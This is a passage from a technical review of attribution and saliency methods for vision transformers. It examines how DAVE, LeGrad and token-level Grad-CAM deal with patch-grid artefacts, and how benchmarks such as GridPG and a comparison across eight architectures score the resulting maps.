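The noise is stronger than the word usually suggests in this setting. Wróbel and colleagues found that ordinary vision transformers benefited from a mixture of noise levels, so they draw a number t between 0 and 0.5 for each copy and use

x_t = (1 − t) x + √(1 − (1 − t)²) ε

where ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. At t = 0.1 this gives 0.9 parts image to 0.44 parts noise. At t = 0.5 it gives half the image and 0.87 parts noise. The noise has the larger coefficient whenever t exceeds 0.29, which would be about two copies in five if t is spread evenly over its range.

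They describe the noise averaging as a low-pass filter, which acts on the space of possible images. It smooths away weights that change quickly when the image changes slightly. It does not make neighbouring pixels in the map more alike, as blurring would. SmoothGrad averages in the same way, but over gradients instead of effective transformations.

### Why shifting removes the grid

On a 224-pixel image, a tenth of the width is about 22 pixels, which allows 45 whole-pixel shifts from −22 to 22. Suppose the network adds 1 to every sixteenth pixel of the map, at a fixed place in each patch, and the object adds 1 at a single pixel of the photograph. Once each map is shifted back to line up with the photograph, the object's 1 falls on the same pixel in all 45 maps, so its average is still 1. The grid's 1s fall on different pixels as the shift changes. Since 45 is 2 × 16 + 13, each pixel of the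 photograph receives a 1 from the grid in either two or three maps, for an average of 0.044 or 0.067. Averaging therefore reduces the grid's contrast from 1 to 0.022, which leaves a nearly flat background.

A smoother pattern leaves slightly more behind. For a wave that repeats every P pixels, averaging over all whole shifts from −m to m leaves a share of

|sin((2m + 1)π/P)| / ((2m + 1) sin(π/P))

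With 16-pixel patches the slowest such wave has P = 16, which gives the following.

| Shifts included in the average | Share of the wave that remains |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| −4 to 4 | 56% |
| −8 to 8 | 6% |
| −22 to 22 | 6% |
| 50 random draws from −22 to 22 | about 15% |

The shifts need to cover at least one whole patch. Increasing the range from 8 pixels to 22 gains nothing here, but the longer range is necessary for a model with 32-pixel patches, and even then 22% of its slowest wave remains. The last row is closest to what DAVE does. Random draws land on some grid positions more often than others, so part of the wave remains by chance, and only more samples would reduce it much further.

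The rotations help away from the centre of the image. A 20-degree rotation moves a point that is 50 pixels from the centre by about 17 pixels, more than the width of a patch, but leaves the centre where it was. The rotations also tilt whatever remains of the grid differently in each copy. A flip contributes little because the patch boundaries on a 224-pixel image are symmetrical, so it mirrors the texture inside each patch but leaves the borders in place.

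SmoothGrad corresponds to the first row of the table, because its noisy copies all share one grid. In the example above, every sixteenth pixel gets a 1 from each copy, so its average is 1 however many copies there are. DAVE's noise averaging would have the same limitation if it did not also move the image.

Averaging over shifts can recover detail that no single map contains. Suppose each map is uniform within every 16-pixel-wide patch, and only one pixel of the photograph matters, so the patch that contains it is bright. A pixel d places to the side shares a patch with it in (16 − d)/16 of the possible grid positions. The average brightness therefore falls linearly from 1 at the pixel that matters to zero 16 pixels away. The peak is in the right place, although each map could only identify the patch. But the peak is broad enough that two equally important pixels 10 places apart would merge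 into one plateau, so a map with a value for every pixel need not be accurate to the pixel.

Averaging does not remove artefacts that follow the image. If isolated bright squares tend to appear on patches of plain sky, they will move when the sky moves, and averaging will spread them into a faint glow over the sky.

### Which step makes the grid fade

Wróbel and colleagues show the same examples at each stage of the construction: input×gradient, the input times the effective transformation, the version averaged over movements, and the finished map. A grid remains after they drop the operator variation and fades only when they average over movements.

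This result is the paper's most useful evidence about what causes the grid. If changes in the attention weights, gates and normalisers produced the grid, it should have disappeared at the second stage. The result fits the patch embedding account better, but it doesn't show that the embedding alone is responsible, because attention weights held constant can still make some patches brighter than others. Wróbel and colleagues attribute the remaining patterns to both the embedding and "attention routing".

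The evidence is a handful of pictures. The appendices report how quickly the average settles and how much the class probability changes when the image is rotated or made noisier, but they contain no scores for DAVE with one of its steps removed. In their conference slides, Wróbel and colleagues add pictures comparing DAVE with a version that puts the operator variation back, for a giant panda, a monarch butterfly and an airliner.

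Some of the grid's fading under spatial averaging may be ordinary blur, because rotated pixels usually land between the original pixel positions and the software has to blend neighbours. A version of DAVE that shifts only by multiples of 16 pixels, without rotating, would be a useful control. If its maps kept their grid and maps made with arbitrary shifts lost it, the fading would be due to moving the patch boundaries.

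The proven guarantees for this step are weaker than the arithmetic above suggests. Averaging over a complete group of transformations, such as all wrapped shifts, is called a Reynolds operator, and it keeps exactly the part of a map that moves with the image. DAVE averages only over a limited range of movements. For this case, Wróbel and colleagues prove that a perfectly equivariant map comes through unchanged and that no map gets larger overall. Both results would also hold for an average that removed none of the grid.

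### GridPG and EnergyPG

DAVE's main test is the grid pointing game, or GridPG, which has nothing to do with the patch grid. Wróbel and colleagues combine four photographs of different classes into a 2×2 picture, ask for the map of one class at a time, and check whether the attribution falls in the right quarter. The main text describes the score as hit or miss, according to whether the highest point of the map lies on the object. The formula in the appendix is different:

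GridPG = (positive attribution in the correct quarter) / (positive attribution in all four quarters)

averaged over 500 such pictures. By this definition a map that spreads its attribution evenly scores 25%. The DINO model in the table learned without labels before getting a linear classifier.

| GridPG, % | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-III-B | DINO-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×gradient | 32.67 | 30.25 | 30.01 | 33.28 |
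| SmoothGrad | 34.27 | 30.18 | 31.48 | 33.13 |
| Integrated gradients | 39.86 | 36.11 | 31.68 | 36.98 |
| LeGrad | 47.71 | 42.58 | 34.62 | 28.96 |
| Chefer-LRP | 54.98 | 55.47 | 52.27 | 49.99 |
| AttnLRP | 58.40 | 54.63 | 53.84 | 37.49 |
| DAVE | 60.19 | 63.52 | 65.76 | 51.33 |

DAVE comes first on every model. It leads the next best method by 12 points on DeiT-III-B but by less than 2 on ViT-B and DINO-B, and the paper gives no error bars to show whether those smaller leads are meaningful. Input×gradient and SmoothGrad do only a little better than an even spread.

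Part of that weakness comes from counting only positive values. Suppose the weights alternate between 4 and −2 in the correct quarter, for an average of 1, and between 3 and −3 in the other three, for an average of 0. Setting the negative values to zero gives an average of 2 in the correct quarter and 1.5 in each of the others, so the score is 2/6.5, or 31%. Averaging neighbouring pixels first raises the score to 100%. Input×gradient could therefore contain much information about the correct quarter and still score near 30%. A blurred version of input×gradient would show how much of DAVE's gain comes from smoothing of any kind, but the comparison doesn't include one.

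GridPG is also a poor measure of how visible the patch grid is. A map that is black outside the correct quarter would score 100% whether that quarter was filled with one flat colour or covered with an obvious grid.

The energy pointing game (EnergyPG) uses single photographs and measures the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box ImageNet's annotators drew around the object. A map that spreads attribution evenly scores the share of the image that the box covers. On ViT-B, DAVE scores 78.60%, behind Chefer-LRP at 80.82% and LeGrad at 80.06%. On the other three models, DAVE leads by half a percentage point to 2.6 points.

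Scoring against a bounding box doesn't penalise Chefer-LRP and LeGrad for producing maps at patch resolution. Nishankar and colleagues make the same point about Grad-CAM, whose peak often lands on a large central object even though its 32-pixel cells don't trace the object's outline. So DAVE's second-class result on ViT-B isn't strong evidence against it, nor do its small leads elsewhere do much to show that its finer detail is correct.

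Wróbel and colleagues also delete pixels, starting with those a map ranks least important, and track the class probability. On ViT-B and DeiT-III-B, the probability stays highest for longest with DAVE. This tests whether the map ranks the right pixels lowest, which are mostly background. DAVE multiplies each weight by the pixel's value, so pixels close to zero tend to rank low. Deletion sets pixels to zero, so deleting these hardly changes the image. This gives DAVE an advantage in the test, which input×gradient shares.

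### An outside test

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which recasts attribution methods as strategies in a two-player game, comes closer to testing the averaging on its own. It applies a form of relevance propagation to a ViT-B/16, once on the original image and once averaged over 50 transformed copies, as DAVE does. Both runs hold the attention weights and normalisers constant. The test uses 565 ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn object outlines, which are a stricter standard than bounding boxes.

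| | Single image | Average over 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attribution on the object | 0.509 | 0.520 |
| Brightest pixel on the object | 72.4% | 76.1% |
| Share of the 1,000 brightest pixels on the object | 0.699 | 0.752 |
| Pixel flipping (lower is better) | 6.97 | 7.72 |
| Block removal (lower is better) | 4.854 | 4.864 |
| Seconds per image | 0.10 | 4.93 |

The averaged map is slightly better at finding the object, though the 95% intervals overlap for the first two measures. It is clearly worse at pixel flipping, which replaces the highest-ranked pixels, up to about a fifth of the image, with an average value and records how high the class score stays. The two maps are practically equal on block removal, which does much the same with squares 39 pixels wide. Averaging seems to have made the ranking of pixels within regions worse without changing the ranking of the regions.

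One explanation is that the fine structure removed by averaging was real. If the network responds more to some positions in a patch than to others, a map that shows this difference picks out pixels whose removal does more damage. But pixel flipping may instead favour uneven maps because they select pixels scattered over many patches, and scattered damage may disrupt a transformer more than a solid block of the same area. Running the flipping test with random pixels at fixed positions within each patch would help distinguish between these explanations.

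Noise averaging doesn't show the same trade-off. In the same experiments, SmoothGrad improved on the plain gradient in both pixel flipping (7.02 against 8.08) and the share of attribution on the object (0.517 against 0.411), even though it can't remove a fixed grid. Noise, rather than the grid, is evidently responsible for much of the raw gradient map's difficulty in locating objects.

The comparison included DAVE, and each method's settings were tuned on separate images. No existing method scored higher than AttnLRP, which put 0.644 of its attribution on the object, while the paper's own tuned method reached 0.711. Chefer-LRP scored 0.615, below AttnLRP, although it had been 20 points ahead of AttnLRP under EnergyPG on ViT-B. The two studies differ in several ways, but scoring against outlines instead of boxes would probably hurt the coarser method.

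A last experiment in *Playing the Network Backward* replaced most of the network's learned weights with random ones and compared each method's map before and after. A map that describes the model should change completely. On a scale where 0 means the two maps rank the pixels in unrelated orders and 1 means the same order, the plain gradient scored 0.00, SmoothGrad 0.01, DAVE 0.18 and integrated gradients 0.27. DAVE and integrated gradients both multiply by the pixel values, which stay the same when the weights change. This probably accounts for much of the similarity.

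Multiplying the averaged weights by the pixel values also affects how to read DAVE's crisp outlines. If the averaged weight is 0.5 everywhere along the edge of a sheep, and the pixel values are 1.5 on the wool and −1 on a dark fence behind it, the finished map jumps from 0.75 to −0.5 at the edge. That outline comes from the photograph, and the weights alone would not show it. Looking at the weights before the multiplication shows whether an outline comes from them or from the photograph.

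### What the averaged map describes

DAVE's 50 copies are all noisy, and almost all are also rotated and shifted, so they generally don't include the photograph the network actually classified. If a pixel has a weight of 3 with the grid in its original position and 1 with the grid anywhere else, the map will show a value close to 1. That may be better for learning what about a sheep leads the network to predict "sheep", but it can hide the cause of one surprising prediction.

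The same averaging makes DAVE's stability less impressive than it looks. Wróbel and colleagues show that DAVE highlights consistent features in the example where AttnLRP and LeGrad highlight different places before and after small changes. One of those changes is a vertical shift of 8 pixels. DAVE averages the original over vertical shifts from −22 to 22 and the moved photograph over the equivalent of −14 to 30, so 37 of the 45 shifts are common to both. Even for the horizontal shift of 20 pixels, 25 of the 45 are shared. This overlap would also raise an equivariance score such as Crabbé and van der Schaar's, unless the test moved the image by more than 44 pixels.

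Choosing the movements means judging which changes should not affect the classification. Wróbel and colleagues settled on 20 degrees after rotating 6,000 ImageNet photographs and finding that class probabilities changed less within that range than outside it. They list automatic selection of the transformations as future work. The flip is the riskiest choice because it is not a small movement. Flipping a photograph of a sheep does not change its class, but for a classifier that tells left-turn signs from right-turn signs, half of the copies would show the wrong sign, and the map would mix evidence for the class with evidence against it. Even within the chosen range, small shifts can change the predicted label. Ding and colleagues found that they change roughly one label in seven on some vision transformers. Recording the class score for each copy would show when this happens, and it requires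 no extra computation because the forward pass already produces the score.

DAVE's values also don't add up to the class score, because the averaged weights are computed on different images from the one they multiply, and the method leaves out each layer's constants (biases). Wróbel and colleagues call these biases an unsolved problem in their talk. In a vision transformer, the position embeddings and the class token's initial value are also constants, so the map leaves out anything they contribute.

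Averaging is more practical for a few images than for a dataset, because fifty samples take fifty forward and backward passes per image. Wróbel and colleagues saw no further improvement in their scores beyond fifty samples, but their evidence that the map itself has settled is less convincing. They measured how much each new sample changed the running average. That change shrinks in proportion to 1/n however noisy the samples are, because the newest sample has a weight of only 1/n. The error in the average shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n. After 100 samples, one more changes the average by about 1% of the typical spread between samples, while the average may still be off by 10% of that spread. Computing the map twice with different random draws and comparing the results would better show which details to trust.

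## Reading the map one patch at a time

DAVE runs the network fifty times so that every pixel gets its own value. Scoring each patch as a whole is another way to deal with the patch grid, and it takes less compute. A map of ViT-B/16 then has 196 values instead of 50,176, and no texture can appear inside a patch.

After the patch embedding, a token is the smallest unit the network handles. The token gradient g_p reflects how the attention layers processed this particular image, while the detail inside the patch comes from multiplying g_p by the matrix Eᵀ, which is the same for every patch and image. Readers who want to know how the network processed an image may therefore lose little by ignoring the detail inside patches.

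Eᵀ g_p still contains a correct derivative for every pixel, which weakens this argument. A single number per patch is a summary of those derivatives, and the several ways to compute it can rank the patches differently.

### Four ways to score a patch

Suppose a patch of four pixels has the scores 3, −3, 1 and 0, and its neighbour scores 1 at every pixel.

| Pixel scores | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values | Sum of positive values |
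|---|---|---|---|
| 3, −3, 1, 0 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The neighbour has a higher signed sum than the other patch but a lower sum of absolute values. If we count only positive values, as GridPG does, the two patches are equal.

If the scores are plain derivatives, the signed sum of 1 means that brightening every pixel in the uneven patch by 0.01 raises the class score by 0.01. The absolute sum of 7 means that changing each pixel by 0.01, in whichever direction increases the class score, raises it by 0.07. If the scores are contributions, as in input×gradient, the signed sum is the better choice because it preserves the total. The absolute sum would give the patch 7 when its net contribution was 1.

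Summing absolute values also inflates the scores of noisy patches. A 16×16 colour patch has 768 derivatives. If each is randomly 1 or −1, their absolute values add up to 768, while their signed sum is typically about 28 away from zero. A patch whose derivatives are all 0.1 sums to about 77 either way, so it looks ten times weaker than the noisy patch when absolute values are summed, but nearly three times stronger when signed values are summed.

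The signed sum of a plain gradient also loses information. It equals the dot product of g_p with the sum of all the columns of E, so it depends on only one direction in token space. In the earlier four-pixel example, the edge detector's weights add up to zero, so the detector contributes nothing to the sum. The signed sums for the two patches are 2 and 0.4, twice the first entries of their token gradients. If the class score depended on a patch only through the edge detector, that patch would have a signed sum of zero.

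Two other rules work on the token directly. The norm of g_p, its length as a vector, is the fastest rate at which the class score can rise as the token moves. This sensitivity to the token isn't quite the same as sensitivity to the image, because the norm counts all directions equally, including those in which changing the pixels hardly moves the token. If one entry of the token came from a filter whose weights were all 0.01, a token gradient of 1 in that entry and 0 elsewhere would have a norm of 1, but every pixel derivative would be only 0.01.

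The remaining rule multiplies the token by its gradient, entry by entry, and adds up the results:

z_p · g_p = (E x_p) · g_p + b · g_p + pos_p · g_p

The term (E x_p) · g_p equals x_p · (Eᵀ g_p), which is the signed sum of input×gradient over the patch. The other two terms come from constants that don't depend on the photograph. If every pixel of the first patch in the four-pixel example has the value 1, the pixels contribute 2. A position embedding of (0.5, 1) would add 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 1, so a third of the patch's score would come from its place in the grid.

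Subtracting a baseline removes these terms. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) defines input×gradient for a quantity inside a network as the difference between its values on two inputs, multiplied by the gradient. Applied to tokens, this gives (z_p − z′_p) · g_p, and b and pos_p cancel because both tokens contain them. The scores then depend heavily on the choice of the second input. In a test on ViT-B/16, Arora and colleagues made the second image by replacing each patch of the first with that patch's average colour. Against that baseline, a patch of perfectly even sky would score zero, even if the network relied on its blue.

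That test, from September 2026, is also a recent example of pooling. Arora and colleagues took one photograph of a dog and a cat and compared how several methods rank the 196 patches as evidence for "basenji" over "Siamese cat". Some of the methods score patches directly, so for a fair comparison they summed the pixel scores from methods such as AttnLRP within each patch. They then kept the top-ranked patches and replaced the rest with their average colours. Their own method, which learns its ranking by training on this kind of replacement, scored highest. With about four patches kept, basenji was already the top class. They treat the result as a check that their algorithm works on a vision transformer, which seems right because they used a single image and trained the method on its own test. The result is weak evidence about AttnLRP at pixel level, because large scores of opposite sign within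 a patch may have cancelled in the sum.

### LeGrad

LeGrad produces patch scores without ever computing a pixel score. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, differentiate with respect to the attention weights, one block at a time:

1. Average all the tokens that the block puts out, and apply the network's classifier to that average. This gives a class score for the block.
2. Differentiate this score with respect to every attention weight in the same block, and set negative derivatives to zero.
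3. For each patch, average the derivatives over all heads and over all the tokens that attend to it.
4. Average the results over the blocks, drop the class token's entry, arrange the other 196 in a 14×14 grid, enlarge it to the size of the photograph, and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

In the earlier example with attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values of 1, 0 and 2, the derivatives u · v_j are 1, 0 and 2 when u is 1. The third token has the largest derivative, although it gets only a tenth of the attention. Each derivative measures the effect of raising one weight while the others stay fixed, but the softmax would lower the others to compensate. Subtracting the current output of 0.8 from each derivative corrects for this and gives 0.2, −0.8 and 1.2. The order is the same, but the first token's score falls from half of the third token's to a sixth.

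LeGrad's backward pass for each block runs only from the block's output to its own attention weights, so nothing can build up over twelve blocks, and the patch embedding plays no part. But LeGrad relies on scores that the network never computes. In ViT-B/16, the classifier was trained on the class token after the last block, whereas LeGrad applies it to an average of all the tokens after earlier blocks, such as the third or fourth.

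Those artificial scores seem to help. Bousselham and colleagues erased image regions from least to most important, as ranked by LeGrad, and measured how well accuracy held up. On a ViT-L/14, the full method scored 54.5. Using only the last block's score lowered this to 49.3, and also keeping the negative derivatives lowered it to 47.8. The smaller ViT-B/16 did best when LeGrad averaged over fewer blocks.

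LeGrad's lead in finding objects depends more on the measure. On ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, its overlap with the outlines was 58.7%, against 40.3% for TextSpan, a method that compares internal features with text. To compute the overlap, Bousselham and colleagues counted every location above 0.5 as part of the object. After rescaling, one very bright patch can push the rest of an object below that cut-off. On average precision, which doesn't depend on a single cut-off, LeGrad leads by only 82.5 to 81.4. Its advantage in overlap may therefore come more from spreading brightness evenly over an object than from ranking locations better.

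Scoring whole patches doesn't get rid of isolated bright squares either. On SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, Bousselham and colleagues found that every method they evaluated highlighted parts of the background, and that the same parts stayed bright whatever the text prompt. To remove them, they made a second map for the empty phrase "a photo of" and blanked out any location that scored above 0.8 in it. This is practical, but it would also blank out any object in those locations.

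### Grad-CAM on tokens

Grad-CAM needs a grid of feature vectors, and the patch tokens of any block can supply one. Bousselham and colleagues describe a common version. It scores patch i by

max(0, Σ w_k z_ik)

where z_ik is entry k of the patch's token at the chosen block, and w_k is the gradient for that entry, averaged over all the tokens. They also divide by the number of entries, which doesn't affect the ranking.

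This method multiplies every token by the same gradient, averaged over all patches, rather than by the token's own gradient. Averaging loses nothing in the last layer of a ResNet, because the network averages its feature map over all locations before the classifier, which gives every location the same gradient. But in a vision transformer, token gradients differ from patch to patch. If two patches have gradients of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the average is zero and the map is black, although the class score depends on both.

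When the classifier reads only the class token, the last block's patch tokens get no gradient, so the weights averaged over them are all zero and the map is blank.

Including the class token in the average stops the map from being blank, because the class token's gradient isn't zero. The map then shows which patch tokens resemble the features the classifier responds to in the class token, and these patches may well coincide with the object. But the map is hard to defend as an explanation, because the prediction doesn't depend on the patch tokens at that point. Replacing them all with random numbers would change the map completely without changing the prediction.

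Taking the tokens from slightly earlier in the network avoids the blank map, because the tokens that enter the last attention layer do have gradients, through their keys and values. Bousselham and colleagues went further back and used layer 8 of ViT-B/16 because it gave the best results. That is a reasonable way to treat a rival method fairly, but someone explaining a single prediction has no benchmark for choosing the layer. Networks that classify from the average of their patch tokens don't produce the blank map in the first place.

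The missing gradient may also explain a result in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*. At the final layer, Grad-CAM and related methods did worse on ViT-B/16 than on convolutional networks. The paper suggests this is because tokens lack the spatial structure of convolutional features. If the gradients were taken at the patch tokens after the last block, they were zero, which would be a simpler explanation for Grad-CAM's result.

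### What published papers mean by Grad-CAM

With so many choices, the name alone doesn't identify a map. The August 2026 audit *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* sorts the options by where in a block the features come from:

- the tokens after the first LayerNorm, which the popular software library pytorch-grad-cam uses
- the attention weights
- the output of each attention head
- the tokens after the second LayerNorm
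- the output of the fully connected layers
- the output of the whole block

The weights can then come from the class token's gradient or from the average over the patch tokens. Six locations, two weightings and twelve blocks give 144 maps for one image and one class, before counting the different ways to combine the heads. The audit shows such maps for a photograph of a terrier. Some highlight the dog, some its surroundings, and some look almost like a negative of the expected map, so anyone free to choose among them could find one that supports their argument.

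The audit's sample started from a Google Scholar search in April 2026, limited to two major open collections of conference papers and the journal *IEEE Access*. Of about 550 candidates, 175 had applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to a vision transformer. The table shows what those 175 papers cited for it.

| Source cited for the method | Papers |
|---|---|
| Only methods designed for convolutional networks | 101 |
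| A justification of their own, or an explicit earlier adaptation to transformers | 26 |
| A paper with such an adaptation, without saying that they used it | 18 |
| Only the pytorch-grad-cam library | 17 |
| Nothing | 13 |

These are counts of citations. A paper that cites only the original Grad-CAM could still state its block and weighting in full, so the 149 papers didn't necessarily leave their choices unstated. The audit doesn't count how many papers in the sample did, but it concludes that most don't describe their adaptation fully. The best-documented cases support this. Thirteen of the 26 papers introduced or properly specified a method of their own, and five of those 13 still didn't say exactly where in the network their features came from.

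Of these 175 papers, 135 used the map only as an illustration, so the gap affects nothing else in them. The other 40 used it for measurement or as part of a larger system, where an unstated choice can change the results.

### What a patch score cannot show

A patch in ViT-B/16 is 16 pixels wide, so in a 224-pixel photograph of a sheep, an eye and the edge of an ear may fall in the same patch. A high score for that patch doesn't show which of them mattered. The score may also hide values with opposite signs, as a signed sum of 1 can hide a 3 and a −3. The score also depends on where the grid falls, because moving the photograph by 8 pixels can put the eye and the ear in different patches.

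Software usually enlarges the 14×14 map smoothly, which makes the patches easy to forget. The certified-explanations paper of June 2025 uses the typical method, bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest patch scores. If two neighbouring patches have scores of 2 and 10, a pixel a quarter of the way from the first centre to the second gets 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4. The enlarged map no longer shows the squares, but that pixel's value is interpolated rather than measured.

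Interpolation also puts every peak at the centre of a patch. If the model relied on an eye in the corner of a patch, the bright spot appears about 11 pixels away from it. In a single image, this effect is easy to confuse with patch-centred highlighting. Averaging all the patches into one tile distinguishes the two, because an enlarged map produces a nearly flat tile.

The "pixel-level" guarantees in the certified-explanations paper are about a map's stability. A guaranteed pixel will stay among the highest-ranked pixels, or stay out of them, when the image changes by less than a set amount. This is useful to know, but it doesn't add detail to a map enlarged from patch tokens, because each pixel's score is still interpolated from the patch scores.

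### Smaller patches

A more direct way to get detail is to train a network with smaller patches. In *An Image Is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches*, Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) used the smallest possible patch, making every pixel a token. They were testing whether a network needs a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, and their models learned well without one. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs 32 pixels wide, a small vision transformer reached 86.4% accuracy with single-pixel tokens and 83.7% with 2×2 patches. On shrunken ImageNet photographs, single-pixel tokens were also more accurate at all three model sizes, by between 0.4 and 1.3 points.

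The obstacle is cost. An image of H × W pixels gives HW/p² tokens when patches are p pixels wide, and every token attends to every other. For a 224-pixel image, leaving out the class token:

| Patch width | Tokens | Attention weights per head |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 196 | 38,416 |
| 8 | 784 | 614,656 |
| 2 | 12,544 | 157 million |
| 1 | 50,176 | 2.5 billion |

Shrinking the image to limit the number of single-pixel tokens lowers the resolution of the gradient map. When Nguyen and colleagues held the number of tokens fixed, single-pixel tokens required a 14×14 image and gave the worst accuracy of all the patch sizes they tried. A gradient map of that network would have no grid inside its patches, but it would have only 196 pixels, as many as the patch map it was meant to improve on.

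At full resolution, the grid should shrink with the patches. With 2-pixel patches, any repeated texture is 2 pixels wide, too fine to notice at normal size. If each token is a single pixel, E has three columns, one for each colour, and every pixel uses the same three. Every pixel also has the same position in its patch, so the repeated texture and the patch-centred highlighting must both disappear.

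Using single-pixel tokens does not necessarily make the map smooth, however. Each pixel then has its own token gradient, whereas neighbouring pixels within a 16-pixel patch share one. The network also has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so any similarity between their gradients has to come from training.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran an experiment that could test the patch embedding account. They swapped pairs of pixels within a limited distance, using the same swaps for every image, and then cut the images into groups of 256 pixels. As a result, the pixels that share a token no longer form a square. If the embedding causes the grid in gradient maps, a map with its pixels returned to their original places should have ragged boundaries instead of straight ones, and longer swaps should make them more ragged.

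Smaller patches don't change the effects of attention and normalisation. A token with a large attention weight or a small standard deviation can still receive far more gradient than its neighbours. This would brighten a square of 256 pixels in ViT-B/16 but only one pixel in a model with single-pixel tokens, where scattered bright pixels would be very hard to tell from ordinary noise.

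## What comparisons between architectures show

If the patch embedding makes gradient saliency maps hard to read, networks whose first layer uses overlapping windows should produce clearer maps. If attention and normalisation are the cause, changing the first layer should matter less than changing the layers after it. Several published comparisons include networks that differ in these ways, but they were designed to rank explanation methods and did not measure the patch grid in the maps.

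### Eight networks and one set of photographs

The broadest comparison is the August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues. They applied 13 explanation methods to eight trained networks, using the same 1,000 photographs throughout. The photographs come from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with pixel-level outlines of the objects. They computed each map for the class the network predicted.

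Three of their scores are useful for plain gradient maps:

- **Share on the object** is the brightness inside the outline divided by the total brightness of the map. The outlines cover 18% of the image on average, so an evenly spread map scores 0.18.
- **The pointing game** records how often the brightest pixel falls inside the smallest box around the outline. These boxes cover 59% of the image on average, and randomly chosen pixels scored 0.61.
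- **Instability** is the largest change in the map over three slightly disturbed copies of the photograph, so lower is better.

| Network | First layer | Share on the object | Pointing game | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Overlapping convolution | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.770 |
| MobileViT-v2 | Overlapping convolution | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.804 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | Overlapping convolution | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.787 |
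| EfficientViT-B2 | Overlapping convolution | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.930 |
| MaxViT-S | Overlapping convolution | 0.28 | 0.58 | 1.123 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | Overlapping patches | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.892 |
| Swin-B | Separate 4-pixel patches | 0.29 | 0.62 | 1.240 |
| ViT-B/16 | Separate 16-pixel patches | 0.30 | 0.65 | 2.692 |

MobileViT combines convolutions with attention. EfficientViT replaces softmax attention with linear attention, which takes less compute, and MaxViT computes attention within local blocks and across a sparse grid of distant tokens.

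On ViT-B/16, the brightest pixel in the saliency map lands inside the object's bounding box only slightly more often than a random pixel would. On Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S, it does no better than chance. It lands in the box much more often on ResNet-50 and MobileViT-v2 than on any of these four models.

A low share of brightness on the object doesn't mean that the patch grid is strong. The average object outline covers an area equal to about 35 patches on ViT-B/16. If the embedding brightens the middle of every patch and dims its rim, it does so both on and off the object, so the share hardly changes. The share falls when background patches have large token gradients, which depend on the layers after the embedding. A pattern could lower the share only if it were about equally strong everywhere, and even then it would have to supply more than half of the total brightness to bring a share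 of 0.44 down to 0.30.

The grid is an even less likely explanation for the instability score, because a fixed grid makes the maps of the disturbed copies more alike, which lowers the score. ViT-B/16 is about 3.5 times as unstable as ResNet-50, which suggests that its token gradients change a lot when the image changes a little. A few extreme photographs could inflate this average, though, as happened with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. In a rerun on 100 photographs, its average instability on ViT-B/16 was 18.1, but the median was only 2.0.

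### Overlapping patches

PVT-v2 is the most direct test of overlap in the benchmark. *PVT v2* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) describes an embedding whose windows are 2S − 1 pixels wide and S pixels apart. In the first layer S is 4, so each window is 7 pixels wide and overlaps the next by 3 pixels. Within every 4×4 square of the image, nine pixels fall in four windows each, six in two, and one in a single window. This uneven coverage could still leave a faint texture that repeats every 4 pixels.

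PVT-v2 also has a 3×3 convolution in the feed-forward part of every block, but its share on the object is 0.32, barely above ViT-B/16's 0.30. Size doesn't explain the gap to ResNet-50, because Wang and colleagues give 25.4 million parameters for PVT-v2-B2 and 25.6 million for ResNet-50. Evidently, neither overlap alone nor starting with ordinary convolutions is enough to concentrate a gradient map on the object, since MaxViT-S starts with ordinary convolutions and has the lowest share of all.

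The type of attention separates networks with high shares from those with low shares better than the first layer does. ViT-B/16, Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S all use a softmax to compute attention weights between pairs of tokens, and their shares run from 0.28 to 0.32. The other four, which have no attention or a form that needs less compute, range from 0.38 to 0.46. This fits the view that attention spreads the gradient into the background. However, the four networks with low shares also use LayerNorm, so the comparison can't separate the effect of attention from that of normalisation, and it's easy to find a pattern in eight networks after seeing the results.

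None of this is evidence against the embedding as the source of the grid. The algebra predicts that overlap weakens the steps at patch borders, but it doesn't address whether the brightest patches lie on the object. A PVT-v2 map could have no grid and still highlight the grass around a sheep. For Swin, which has non-overlapping 4-pixel patches, the only evidence about texture is the window-aligned pattern that Nishankar and colleagues reported as an impression.

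### Size, training and faithfulness

The two EfficientViT networks share a design, but the smaller one, with about 9 million parameters, scores 0.86 in the pointing game, while the larger one, with about 24 million, scores 0.66. That drop is bigger than the one from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16, so differences in size could account for much of the apparent effect of architecture. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark can't separate size from architecture. They also used one released version of each network, and the training recipes differ. A ViT-B/16 trained another way might well score differently.

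The benchmark used a single random seed. Computing a plain gradient map involves no randomness, so with the photographs fixed, the seed doesn't affect the share on the object or the pointing game. It does affect the instability score, which depends on random disturbances.

A bigger problem is that an accurate map can miss the object. If a network recognises sheep partly by the grass, an accurate map should highlight grass. Faithfulness scores are supposed to check whether a map is accurate by changing pixels and comparing the effect on the class score with the values in the map. One of them, faithfulness correlation, averaged between −0.072 and 0.085 for every combination of method and network, with a standard deviation across images of roughly 0.22 to 0.25. A statistical test on the 11 methods that work on all eight networks could not reject the hypothesis that they perform equally well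 (p = 0.57).

On the other faithfulness score, which removes pixels in steps, the plain gradient scored 0.307 on MaxViT-S, 0.138 on ResNet-50 and −0.050 on ViT-B/16. MaxViT-S therefore had the best score on this measure, even though its maps were the worst at finding the object. It may really respond to the background, in which case its maps are better than their localisation scores suggest. But this second score didn't separate the methods convincingly either (p = 0.055 after correction for the number of tests).

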